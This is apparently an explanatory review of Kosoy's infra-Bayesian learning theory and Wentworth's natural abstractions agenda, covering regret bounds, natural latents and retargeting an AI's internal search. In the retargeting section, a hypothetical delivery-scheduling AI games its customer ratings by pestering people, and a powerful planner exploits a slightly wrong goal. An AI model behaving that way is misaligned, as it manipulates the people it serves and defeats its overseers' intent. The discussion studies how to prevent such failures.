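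She proved that regret grows as √T for a large class of these problems, the same rate as in ordinary bandits, even though the learner's hypotheses are incomplete. The result was a clear advance on non-realizability, but it gives no guarantee about computation time.

### Sequential decisions, 2025

Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to a much larger family of problems, including reinforcement learning over repeated episodes. They defined a quantity that measures how much earning reward can conflict with gathering information. It is roughly the reward a learner could lose if the true hypothesis were one that its next actions would hardly distinguish from its current beliefs. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but together they determine which classes of hypotheses can be learned with regret that grows more slowly than some power of T below 1.

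For environments with S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, they proved these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Earlier bound, by other researchers | H² · (S·A·T²)^(1/3) |
| Appel and Kosoy | H · √(S³·A·T) |

The new bound grows more slowly than the old one with the number of episodes, T, but faster with the number of states, S. Dividing one bound by the other shows that the new one is better only once T exceeds about S⁷A/H⁶, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the threshold is 50 episodes, but with 100 states it is 500 million. Appel and Kosoy also improved the 2024 result for linear bandits, where regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square.

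Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match the √T rate. An efficient algorithm already existed for learners that can see the adversary's choices, but a robot can't see everything its environment might have done. The theorem also does not cover permanent mistakes, because the same set of possibilities is available at the start of each episode.

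*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, June 2025) studies learners that make predictions but take no actions. A forecaster may answer "rain or snow", and the answer counts as correct if it includes the actual weather and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. This result also concerns incomplete hypotheses, but little about agents follows from it because a forecaster's answers do not change the weather.

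### Making the algorithms fast, 2026

In March 2026, Kosoy started a series on predicting sequences of symbols. She wants predictors that run quickly, have a proved limit on their mistakes, and become almost perfect on a rich range of patterns. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor behind AIXI, and nobody has proved strong limits on the mistakes deep learning makes.

The method is to measure how complicated a sequence is and then limit the mistakes in terms of that measure. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, used two measures, one of them the size of the smallest automaton that can work out any symbol from its position written in base k. An automaton here is a simple machine that reads digits one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. For an automaton with m states that reads the last digit first, Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological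 sequence prediction II*, proved that a fast predictor makes at most a constant times

k·m·log(km)·log n

mistakes on a sequence of n symbols. Take the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts 0110100110010110. Each symbol depends on whether its position, written in binary, has an odd or even number of ones, so two states are enough. Over the first million symbols the formula comes to about 160 times the constant.

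She calls this measure "rather contrived" for most practical uses, because there is usually no natural base in which to write the position. The July paper therefore also has a more flexible measure, whose predictor runs in polynomial time but may need a lot of memory. In September, Kosoy gave up some of that flexibility in *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) to get a predictor that is very efficient in both time and memory on highly structured sequences. She doesn't know whether this trade-off is avoidable.

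This work bears on Problem 1, which calls for a practical way for a computer to favour simple hypotheses. Kosoy describes her measures as "candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity", the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. The predictors only observe, but an agent also has to choose actions, and its observations are usually noisy.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems whose environment has no changing state. To keep the computation finite, the program stores only the corner points of an infradistribution, much as one can describe a polygon by its corners. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners, and it chose the single box in Newcomb's problem. An agent designed to maximise its worst case ought to do better on worst-case regret, so the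 experiment mostly shows that the mathematics can run as a program.

In October, Kosoy and Pathak returned to the linear bandit problems of 2024 to study how much computation the learner needs. For the case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, they found a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits.

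The algorithm represents its evidence as an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arms and average outcomes that it considers plausible so far.

1. For each arm, it adds a penalty to the reward from every possible outcome and takes the lowest total, so that implausible outcomes count for less. The penalty is λ times the squared distance from the ellipsoid's centre, on a scale where the surface is at distance 1.
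2. It picks the arm with the best score and plays it repeatedly.
3. After each round, it multiplies the squared distance of the average outcome by the number of rounds it has just played on this arm. Once the result reaches 1, it enlarges the ellipsoid and goes back to the first step.

Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so only about log T enlargements can happen. The total regret is about λ·log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T balances the two terms and gives a regret of about √T·log T. A simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has a regret of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the simpler version's regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

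Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide probability among finitely many possibilities) or if the arms form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). They also found a case where planning is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. These results concern the hardest instances, so an algorithm might still do well on typical ones. But they make it unlikely that researchers can extend the October theorem to realistic environments by relaxing its assumptions one at a time.

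### The 2023 list in October 2026

| Problem | State of the work |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational constraints | Partial: fast predictors for structured sequences and one fast bandit learner, but no usable prior for realistic environments |
| 2. Guarantees: traps | Open, with several proposed approaches |
| 2. Guarantees: passwords | Open, with a proposed kind of bound but no proof |
| 2. Guarantees: non-realizability | Partial, and the furthest along: regret bounds for bandits and for repeated episodes |
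| 3. Value ontology and 4. Cartesian privilege | Partial: a framework from 2021 and a repair from 2025, but no regret bounds |
| 5. Descriptive agent theory | A tentative measure of agency, and a uniqueness conjecture that is false as stated |

Kosoy named four next steps for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning in 2023. Appel and Kosoy completed much of the first, extending the bandit result to sequential decisions, and Kosoy and Pathak began work on the computational complexity. Another step was to prove regret bounds for infradistributions that are more general than credal sets. The regret papers of 2024, 2025 and October 2026 all use plain credal sets, so their theorems don't yet use the part of the theory that keeps an agent's plans consistent.

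Interactions between agents are also unresolved. If Alice and Bob each learn by considering the same class of strategies for the other, Alice may end up using a strategy outside that class, which leaves Bob with no true hypothesis about her. This is the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) credits Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein with the first solution, which gives every agent access to a shared "reflective oracle". Kosoy objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if one designer had coordinated them. She and Pathak still consider the problem open, at least for a general and natural class of strategies. The disagreement is about what counts as a solution, and Kosoy's stricter standard makes sense for an AI that has to deal with humans.

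### Who is doing the work

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and her work there is also her doctoral research at the Technion in Haifa. She posted an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, on the site Manifund to hire a third researcher. It listed a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from funders including ARIA, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. The request raised nothing on Manifund, but by October 2026 Pathak was also publishing from CORAL. Some people outside CORAL also work on the theory, including Ogren, who works on physicalism, and the fifteen researchers behind the 2026 implementation, who worked through a mentoring programme called SPAR.

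The pace of publication has picked up. Kosoy's list of posts has no technical article for more than fifteen months after infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021. Counting the thesis, her name is on one paper from 2024, two from 2025 and four from the first ten months of 2026. AI may be part of the reason. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, after months of brainstorming with OpenAI's models. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T.

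### Is the agenda underrated?

One complaint is that hardly anyone can follow the work. In 2022, Kosoy and Appel advertised a job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes research papers on reinforcement learning and decision theory. The newer papers are easier for readers who already know learning theory, because they treat standard problems and compare their bounds with other researchers'.

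Having few readers also means the work gets few independent checks. This is a bigger worry for the older material, which came out mainly as forum posts. The 2025 regret paper was peer reviewed at the Conference on Learning Theory. The October 2026 paper raises a new concern because AI models drafted its appendix, which contains the full proofs, from the authors' notes. The authors revised those drafts over many rounds, but a subtle error could still survive if nobody else works through the proofs.

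A supporter could argue that the short list of theorems reflects a tiny team more than a weak idea. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the researchers had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, and the funding request suggests that money limited hiring. Later results partly support her, because the programme met some of its own targets and improved on bounds from outside the alignment field. But those results mostly concern one part of Problem 2, so they are weak evidence that the same people, working at the same rate, will solve the problems of traps or value inference.

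The theorems are also far from describing trained neural networks. None of them covers a language model, and the October algorithm works only when outcomes satisfy linear equations inside a ball. Kosoy hopes that a theory of how learners exploit structure built from smaller parts will either explain why deep learning generalises or lead to competing algorithms with proved guarantees. An explanation might let the theorems apply to systems that companies already build, but new algorithms would have to become about as capable as neural networks before developers had much reason to switch.

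## How would natural abstractions make an AI's goals readable and changeable?

Wentworth wants to align AI systems that developers have already trained or are still training, so his plan doesn't depend on new algorithms catching up with neural networks. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes his "median happy trajectory", which ends with retargeting the search at one of the AI's own concepts. Researchers would first have to resolve their confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to read a trained network and trust that reading in new situations.

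Nearly all the research is in the first step. Many people already work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, most of them without a theory of abstraction. Wentworth thinks their methods break too easily to support the later steps.

### Why abstraction comes first

Wentworth doesn't expect events to follow any one plan, so he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that obstruct many different plans. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Nobody could have known in advance which design would work, but making prototypes quickly and seeing the fields and charges inside them would have helped with almost any design. He thinks understanding abstraction would help in the same way with most alignment plans.

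A network is a huge collection of numbers, and interpretability researchers have to decide which groups of them to treat as concepts. Some pick single neurons, and others pick directions in the space of all the neurons' activity or simple components of the weights. These units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Many people take this as a sign that networks are too messy to describe in human terms.

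Wentworth thinks the researchers chose the wrong units because those were easy to measure. Similarly, someone who assumed that every letter of the alphabet had its own meaning would find "t" in sentences about everything, and might conclude that English is hopelessly complicated. He draws some confidence from biology, where he once assumed that people couldn't make sense of evolved systems, then found that gene networks are full of structure people can follow. That is a reason to keep looking for better units, but it doesn't show what they are, so he wants a theory of abstraction that would.

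The same difficulty appears in plans that don't involve examining a network's internals. Somebody who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in their model of the world, and the equations of physics contain no term for trees. To state the wish exactly, we have to say what the variable refers to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and it is close to Kosoy's problem of value ontology. Kosoy makes all values about computations, while Wentworth hopes to find high-level structure in the world that people and AIs would both pick out.

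He is also sceptical of the general approach behind PSI, Kosoy's protocol, which is to find a part of the world that compresses well when described as an agent, learn its goal, and optimise for that. He considers this one of the bad ideas that theorists tend to start from. He once tried a toy version, searching for a simple Bayesian model inside a set of equations for how *E. coli* bacteria steer by chemical signals. The answer was extremely unstable because the definition of an agent left too much open. He concluded that theorists had left out constraints, probably including a requirement that an agent's concepts correspond to things around it. The warning is relevant to PSI, but a single toy test with a different definition can't refute Kosoy's measure of agency.

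### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split his hypothesis into three claims.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: people use these summaries as concepts in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

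The first two claims are empirical and the third is mathematical. "Far away" can mean far in time as well as space. For example, someone predicting where a sled will end up needs to know its speed but can ignore the motion of its individual atoms. Wentworth adds in a set of slides that something like this must be true fairly often, or science wouldn't work the way it does.

Wentworth and his research partner David Lorell note in *Natural Latents* (2025) that some everyday facts also point towards convergence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so the two argue that babies must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Interpretability researchers find many recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and developers have had some success in merging different networks.

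The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because most networks learn from text and pictures that people made. They could pick up human concepts this way even if those concepts weren't natural abstractions. People in different cultures and trades also divide up the world differently. The hypothesis could still be true if there is a limited set of natural abstractions and each mind's interests determine which ones it learns. Even then, human values might not be in that set.

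Wentworth's standard example is an ideal gas, a simple model in which molecules bounce around in a box. Suppose an observer measures the position and speed of every molecule with a tiny error. Each collision multiplies the error. If the error grew tenfold each time, it would move from the twentieth decimal place to the first after nineteen collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. The measurements soon become useless for predicting the motion of any particular molecule.

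Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. Anyone's best forecast is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula that uses those quantities to calculate how many molecules move at each speed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth argues that this is equally true for a human, an alien and a superintelligence, however their minds work, because it is a fact about the gas. An observer would need perfect knowledge of the starting conditions to do better.

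He generalised the point in the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Under the theorem, information can travel far through many steps only if nearly every step conserves it almost perfectly. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player passes on the wrong answer 1% of the time. After 100 players, the answer is right only about 57% of the time, little better than guessing. But if the players never change the number of words in a message, the last player knows how many words the first one said.

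The theorem holds because a step can lose information about the original message but cannot add any. The amount that remains therefore falls towards some final level, which may be zero, and close to that level each further step loses almost nothing. A 2023 review of the programme, *Natural Abstractions*, includes a formal proof.

This result is weaker than the hypothesis. It doesn't show that the surviving information is compact enough for a mind to use, or that people have a word for it. For a gas, physics gives us a short list of conserved quantities, but we would need a separate argument to get from the theorem to a concept like "tree".

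### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature behind a thermometer reading. Given two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

| Condition | Exact form | Approximate form |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other | P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ) | With Λ known, X₁ and X₂ share at most ε bits of information |
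| Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ | Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂ | The entropy of Λ is at most ε bits given X₁, and also given X₂ |

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by observing those in the other.

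A coin with an unknown bias, or probability of heads, illustrates the conditions more exactly. We flip it 1,000 times and call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂. If X₁ contains 350 heads, we should expect roughly 350 in X₂ too, so the two halves are related. But if we already know that the bias is 0.7, seeing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

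It meets the redundancy condition approximately. If the bias is p, the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/500)

which is about 0.022 for a nearly fair coin. Each half therefore gives an estimate that is usually within 0.022 of the true bias, and the two estimates are usually close to each other. This makes the bias an approximate natural latent.

The halves can only agree on an approximate bias, because 500 flips are too few to determine every decimal place. If we round to the nearest tenth and the coin is fair, each half gives the right answer about 97% of the time. But if the true bias is 0.55, each half is about as likely to give 0.5 as 0.6. Coarser rounding would produce fewer disagreements, but the rounded value would then explain less of what the halves have in common.

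The definition works much better for things that come in separate kinds. Suppose a factory makes only coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The points halfway between these biases are more than four standard deviations from the nearest bias, so either half of the flips almost always identifies the kind of coin. Knowing the kind also explains everything the halves have in common.

Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on how we divide the observations. We learn very little about a coin's bias from one flip, so the bias is not a natural latent over 1,000 separate flips. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones, which usually makes the errors much smaller.

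Some systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always give the same value for some quantity and are otherwise independent. The heights of two siblings are correlated, but no useful fact about one sibling's height always holds for the other's. The two heights therefore have no exact natural latent, even though shared genes and upbringing could explain the correlation.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

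Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to answer a question about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned models of the same environment. The agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with completely different latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out hers?

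The first theorem is that a latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. To see why in the exact case, suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and a second latent, R, can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

1. Fix the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. The value of R calculated from X₁ must then be independent of the value calculated from X₂.
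3. Those two values are always equal, and a quantity can only be independent of itself if it is constant.
4. So for each value of Λ there is just one possible value of R, which means that Λ determines R.

The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the exact bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

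If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, because the paper requires each agent's latents to fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

If Alice and Bob are both predicting flips of a coin from the factory, and Alice's latent is the kind of coin, Bob's might be the kind of coin plus the serial number of the machine that made it. Anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out Alice's by ignoring the serial number.

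The converse also holds. If Alice wants a guarantee that works for every latent Bob might use, her latent has to be natural. Bob can always use X₁ itself as his latent. It satisfies the mediation condition because once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

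Adding the coin's colour to Alice's latent shows what goes wrong without redundancy. If colour has no effect on the flips, her latent still explains them as well as before. But if Bob has never seen the coin, nobody could work out its colour from what he knows.

Wentworth and Lorell can therefore call their conditions the most general ones that guarantee translation, as long as Bob's latent may be anything that satisfies mediation. A real AI is unlikely to use 500 raw coin flips as a concept. If researchers knew more about how AIs form concepts, they could rule out such latents, and weaker conditions might be enough to guarantee translation.

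Wentworth and Lorell used a looser, "stochastic" definition in a March 2025 draft, which allowed a latent to contain random noise. Two people's natural latents could therefore differ by an unrelated coin toss, and the theorem needed an extra assumption to deal with this. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) does this by looking for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. The paper also claims that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. This would connect the two definitions, but the original proof had a flaw. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples to one of its steps, and a replacement proof appeared in August 2026.

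### From the theorem to a readable AI

In the intended application, Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. If a human concept is a natural latent and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the information needed to recover that concept is somewhere in the AI's latents, however unfamiliar they look.

The strongest of those assumptions is that the person and the AI already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. An AI that could predict coin flips by watching the flipper's thumb would assign different probabilities from a person who couldn't, so the theorem would not apply to those flips. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires exact agreement on predictions. The gas example gives some reason to expect agreement even with a much more capable AI, because chaos limits what any realistic observer can predict in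 the same way. It is less clear that anything similar limits predictions about people or economies, where a better model might keep finding patterns that we miss.

The agents also have to divide the world into the same two parts, and the AI's latents have to account for everything that connects those parts. Neither condition is guaranteed for a neural network, which doesn't come with a labelled list of latent variables.

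Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't provide a method of translation. One latent can determine another even if nobody can compute the second from the first. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text from an encrypted message, but an ordinary reader couldn't. Interpretability researchers need a concept that they can find and decode in reasonable time, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that people would have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

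The theorem doesn't cover everything Wentworth wants from a theory of abstraction. We can use natural latents to identify which quantities belong in a high-level description of a system, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but they help little with finding the best way to write those quantities down or the laws that connect them. They also don't show where a trained network stores such a quantity, which would require the "grand theorem" he hopes for.

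He thinks researchers could use such a theorem to build a "pragmascope", an instrument for measuring which things in an environment are natural abstractions. They would train a network on the environment, look at the structures the theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read. He thinks this would also help philosophers, who spend much of their time trying to say exactly what people mean by a word.

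### Retargeting the search

Reading an AI's concepts doesn't change what it does. Wentworth described how to change its goal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that the AI has an internal concept for some suitable target, and that training has given it a general-purpose search process, a part that can take in many goals and return a plan for each. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would do three things.

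1. Find the AI's internal concept of the target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it plans for that target.

For example, an AI that schedules deliveries might have learned to plan for high customer ratings, and might get them by pestering people until they give five stars. Engineers would find where "high ratings" enters the planner and replace it with the AI's own concept of "what the customer asked for". The AI would keep all its knowledge of roads and warehouses.

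Engineers who could set an AI's goal directly would have solved inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal chosen for it. They would still face outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He also expects that engineers would probably have to write the target in the AI's internal language, because the AI might not have a ready-made concept for it, and repeat the retargeting throughout training so that a misaligned AI doesn't emerge first.

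The chosen concept doesn't have to match the human one perfectly. Suppose we score outcomes out of 100 and the AI's concept is never wrong by more than one point. The plan the AI rates highest is then at most two points worse than the best plan available. But the error has to be small everywhere. If the concept is accurate for ordinary deliveries and badly wrong about strange ones, a powerful planner may find a strange delivery that scores well but nobody wants. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where he thinks a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

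In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, other researchers questioned the assumption about search. One argued that searching through plans takes too much computation, so training will favour learned shortcuts. An AI might still pick the best of ten plans, or a million, but most of its behaviour would then depend on which plans it came up with, and retargeting might only change how it chose among them.

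Wentworth replied that a good search process works by breaking a problem into smaller ones, not by listing complete plans. It can also generate shortcuts by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any starting point and any exit. He expects most shortcuts to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they would still work after the goal changed. Engineers would replace only the goal of the top-level problem, the "outermost call", and let the AI keep setting its own smaller problems. The critic accepted that an AI could be built this way but still expected search to play only a minor part in real systems.

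The chess program Stockfish is a good test of Wentworth's reply. It does search, but another commenter pointed out that many of its shortcuts only help it win. If somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its judgement of which positions are winning and its tables of solved endgames would be no use. A retargeted AI might understand its new goal and still be much worse at pursuing it than rival systems trained for their own goals. How much this matters depends on the competition, and a third commenter thought that people with such good tools could probably retarget every AI that mattered, in which case some lost efficiency would be tolerable.

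Humans are Wentworth's best example of a search process that accepts almost any goal. He described a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set the moderation rules for a website. He conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time and rarely use this ability.

Retargeting also benefits less from partial interpretability than some alternatives do. Engineers who could read only a tenth of a network would probably not find both the search process and the target, and retargeting requires both. In debate, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge, even a crude interpretability tool could help one AI show that the other is thinking about making a pathogen.

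Researchers may not know what to look for. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that they lack a good picture of which algorithms networks learn, and that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond the familiar examples. Wentworth's fallback is that an AI without a search process might not be very dangerous. That is a guess, and it could be wrong. An AI that had learned a very large number of effective habits might do a lot of harm without a single planner for engineers to retarget.

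## Is the natural abstractions work getting closer to its goal?

The mathematics has improved a lot since 2021, but by the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had not turned it into a tool for reading an AI's concepts. Wentworth writes a progress report at the end of each year, so we can compare what he expected with what happened. He is unusually open about failures in these reports, though he is judging his own work.

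### The yearly reports

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave his approach a better than even chance of working before artificial general intelligence arrived. He hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he moved on to studying modularity, or why networks and living things develop separate parts with different functions.

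A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with roughly three spent on the core concepts and five on the theory-practice gap, and some overlap between them. He thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years left.

The algorithms for calculating natural abstractions were not ready, however. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate these abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it "basically did not work". A test on a small network that generates handwritten digits went better. Wentworth noticed that theoretical work was progressing faster than he had expected and practical work more slowly. He warned that this can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality, though the difference was too small to worry him yet.

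Natural latents were the main advance of 2023. Wentworth's earlier mathematics needed infinitely large systems and a map of which variables influence which, but natural latents work for finite systems and any probabilistic model. *The Plan − 2023 Version* names one big gap, which is how abstraction works when nothing is uncertain, as in pure mathematics. He hoped category theorists would fill it.

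| End of | Main obstacle | Claimed progress | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Understanding and measuring abstraction | The Telephone Theorem | About 5 years to a workable paradigm; privately, 8 years for the whole plan |
| 2022 | Theory again, after the first experiments | Cleaner mathematics; one successful test on a small network | 7 years |
| 2023 | Linking abstractions in the world to structures in networks | Natural latents | None |
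| 2024 | The theory-practice gap | More theory of natural latents, including a version for AIXI-style predictors | No number of years, but a need to work 3 to 4 times faster |
| 2025 | Finding the next core piece of theory | Further results on natural latents | None |

According to the private schedule, the core concepts would be ready around the end of 2024. A year later, Wentworth was still looking for the next one and did not know what it would look like. The theory has clearly taken longer than he planned, though he didn't miss a sharp deadline, because he had always expected theory and practice to overlap.

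Wentworth also came to expect less help from other researchers. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that most alignment researchers would turn to decoding the internal language of neural networks within a year or two. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on shared questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He now expected to do more of the work with Lorell.

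### The image editor

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two spent three to four months trying to put the theory into practice quickly by building an image editor on top of an existing image generator. A user would edit a picture by changing a natural latent inside the network. If natural latents match human concepts, the picture should change in a way that makes sense to a person. For example, the user might move one person's head and leave everything else alone.

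They chose the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping it would either work or teach them something by failing. It didn't work very well, and Wentworth later called the project "a pretty major mistake" because they had learned so little. One risk of taking shortcuts is that when a crude version fails, nobody can tell whether the problem was the theory or one of the shortcuts.

When a reader asked about the digit network, Wentworth said the 2022 results had been about as good as the new ones. He considered only the new ones a failure because he now wanted specific changes, whereas in 2022 he had accepted any that looked natural.

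Another attempt, on fluid simulation, took several weeks and produced nothing notable. Engineers who simulate a fluid at several scales must choose which averages to track at each scale. If natural latents could identify the right averages automatically, the simulator might be far faster for the same accuracy. It would also be an excellent milestone, because outsiders could compare it with existing simulators without understanding the theory.

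Earlier in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had estimated that they would need to be about three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Taken literally, this means that at their current pace they would finish between a quarter and a third of the necessary work in the time they had. The estimate was a rough feeling, but they were the two people best placed to judge. Wentworth thought the increase was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and because a working product would quickly show them where the theory went wrong. The image editor was supposed to provide that feedback.

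AI systems might provide some of the increase. For instance, OpenAI's models helped Kosoy and Pathak improve a regret bound. But Kosoy and Pathak knew what they wanted to prove, while Wentworth and Lorell are often looking for the right definition. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth expects to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks this will be limited by how well people can tell real progress from work that only looks like it.

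### What was left at the end of 2025

Wentworth calls natural latents a "foothold" on the core problem, and thinks they may be the only rigorous one anyone has found. He thinks he and Lorell can make a little more progress with them before they need another foothold. He divides the remaining work into two parts, one about the world and one about the minds that model it.

On the territory side he lists four likely obstacles.

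- Circuit diagrams, flow charts and most other technical drawings consist of boxes joined by lines. He wants to know why this format suits so many systems, and whether it can express every natural abstraction.
- Natural latents don't determine the best way to write down the information in a summary.
- They don't supply the laws that connect the variables either.
- Nobody knows an efficient way to go back from the summary to the details. To generate a realistic small patch of a system, we would first need realistic surroundings for the patch, and generating those is another unsolved problem.

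One commenter answered the question about diagrams by saying that people draw boxes and lines because human minds can only keep track of a few causes at once. Methanol, for example, freezes at about −98°C, and nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need a huge number of arrows and no reader could follow it. If that is right, the format reflects a human limit and may not carry over to an AI, which would be awkward for the programme.

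The mind side is less developed. Wentworth wants to work out how networks store patterns without first knowing what the patterns are. Researchers could then look inside trained networks to discover which abstractions are natural. He thinks working this out will probably require singular learning theory or something like it. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns.

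Another commenter objected that the standard version of that theory describes a learner that in effect tries every possible setting, while real training improves a network by small steps. Suppose a skill needs 1,000 interlocking parts. If none of them helps until all are in place, training takes something like e^(1000c) steps, where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the skill in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time is more like e^(50c). With c = 0.1, that is about 150 steps instead of about 10^43. The commenter had not fully worked out the mathematics, but the objection matters for natural abstractions because a network may never learn a useful concept if no series of small improvements leads to it.

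### Can a longer list be progress?

The list of remaining steps has grown. In 2021, abstraction was the first step, and Wentworth expected to do most of the rest with "selection theorems", results about which structures training and evolution tend to produce. By 2023 he had made selection theorems the second half of the abstraction problem. He also listed some likely later problems, including agents that copy themselves and a theory of what words mean. At the end of 2025 he was still working on abstraction.

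A longer list of open questions can still mean less work remains. A mechanic who starts with "the car won't start" and finds four faulty parts has more to fix on paper but is much closer to a working car. The territory side looks a bit like this, because "How do we get from a summary back to the details?" is much narrower than "What is abstraction?" The older results have also survived, since Wentworth still relies on both the Telephone Theorem and natural latents.

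The comparison works less well for the mind side, where the central question is almost as broad as it was in 2021. A mechanic also knows what the parts cost, whereas Wentworth can name his four obstacles but hasn't said how long any of them should take, and solving them could reveal new ones. If the theory let people do something they couldn't do before, that would be better evidence of progress. The efficient algorithm he hoped for in early 2022 would have counted, but the finished pieces he lists in 2025 don't include one.

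### The 2023 reviews

Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan wrote the most thorough outside review, *Natural Abstractions*. They checked their understanding with Wentworth, wrote out formal proofs of some of his results, and criticised the programme. He agreed with much of the criticism.

| Criticism in 2023 | Wentworth's reply | Situation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems need infinite systems | Agreed, and he was working on it | Natural latents fixed this |
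| They don't cover how a mind encodes an abstraction | Agreed, and he expected it to be his main task in the near future | Still open |
| The definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables | Physics strongly favours one way of dividing it | The translation theorem still assumes that both agents use the same division |
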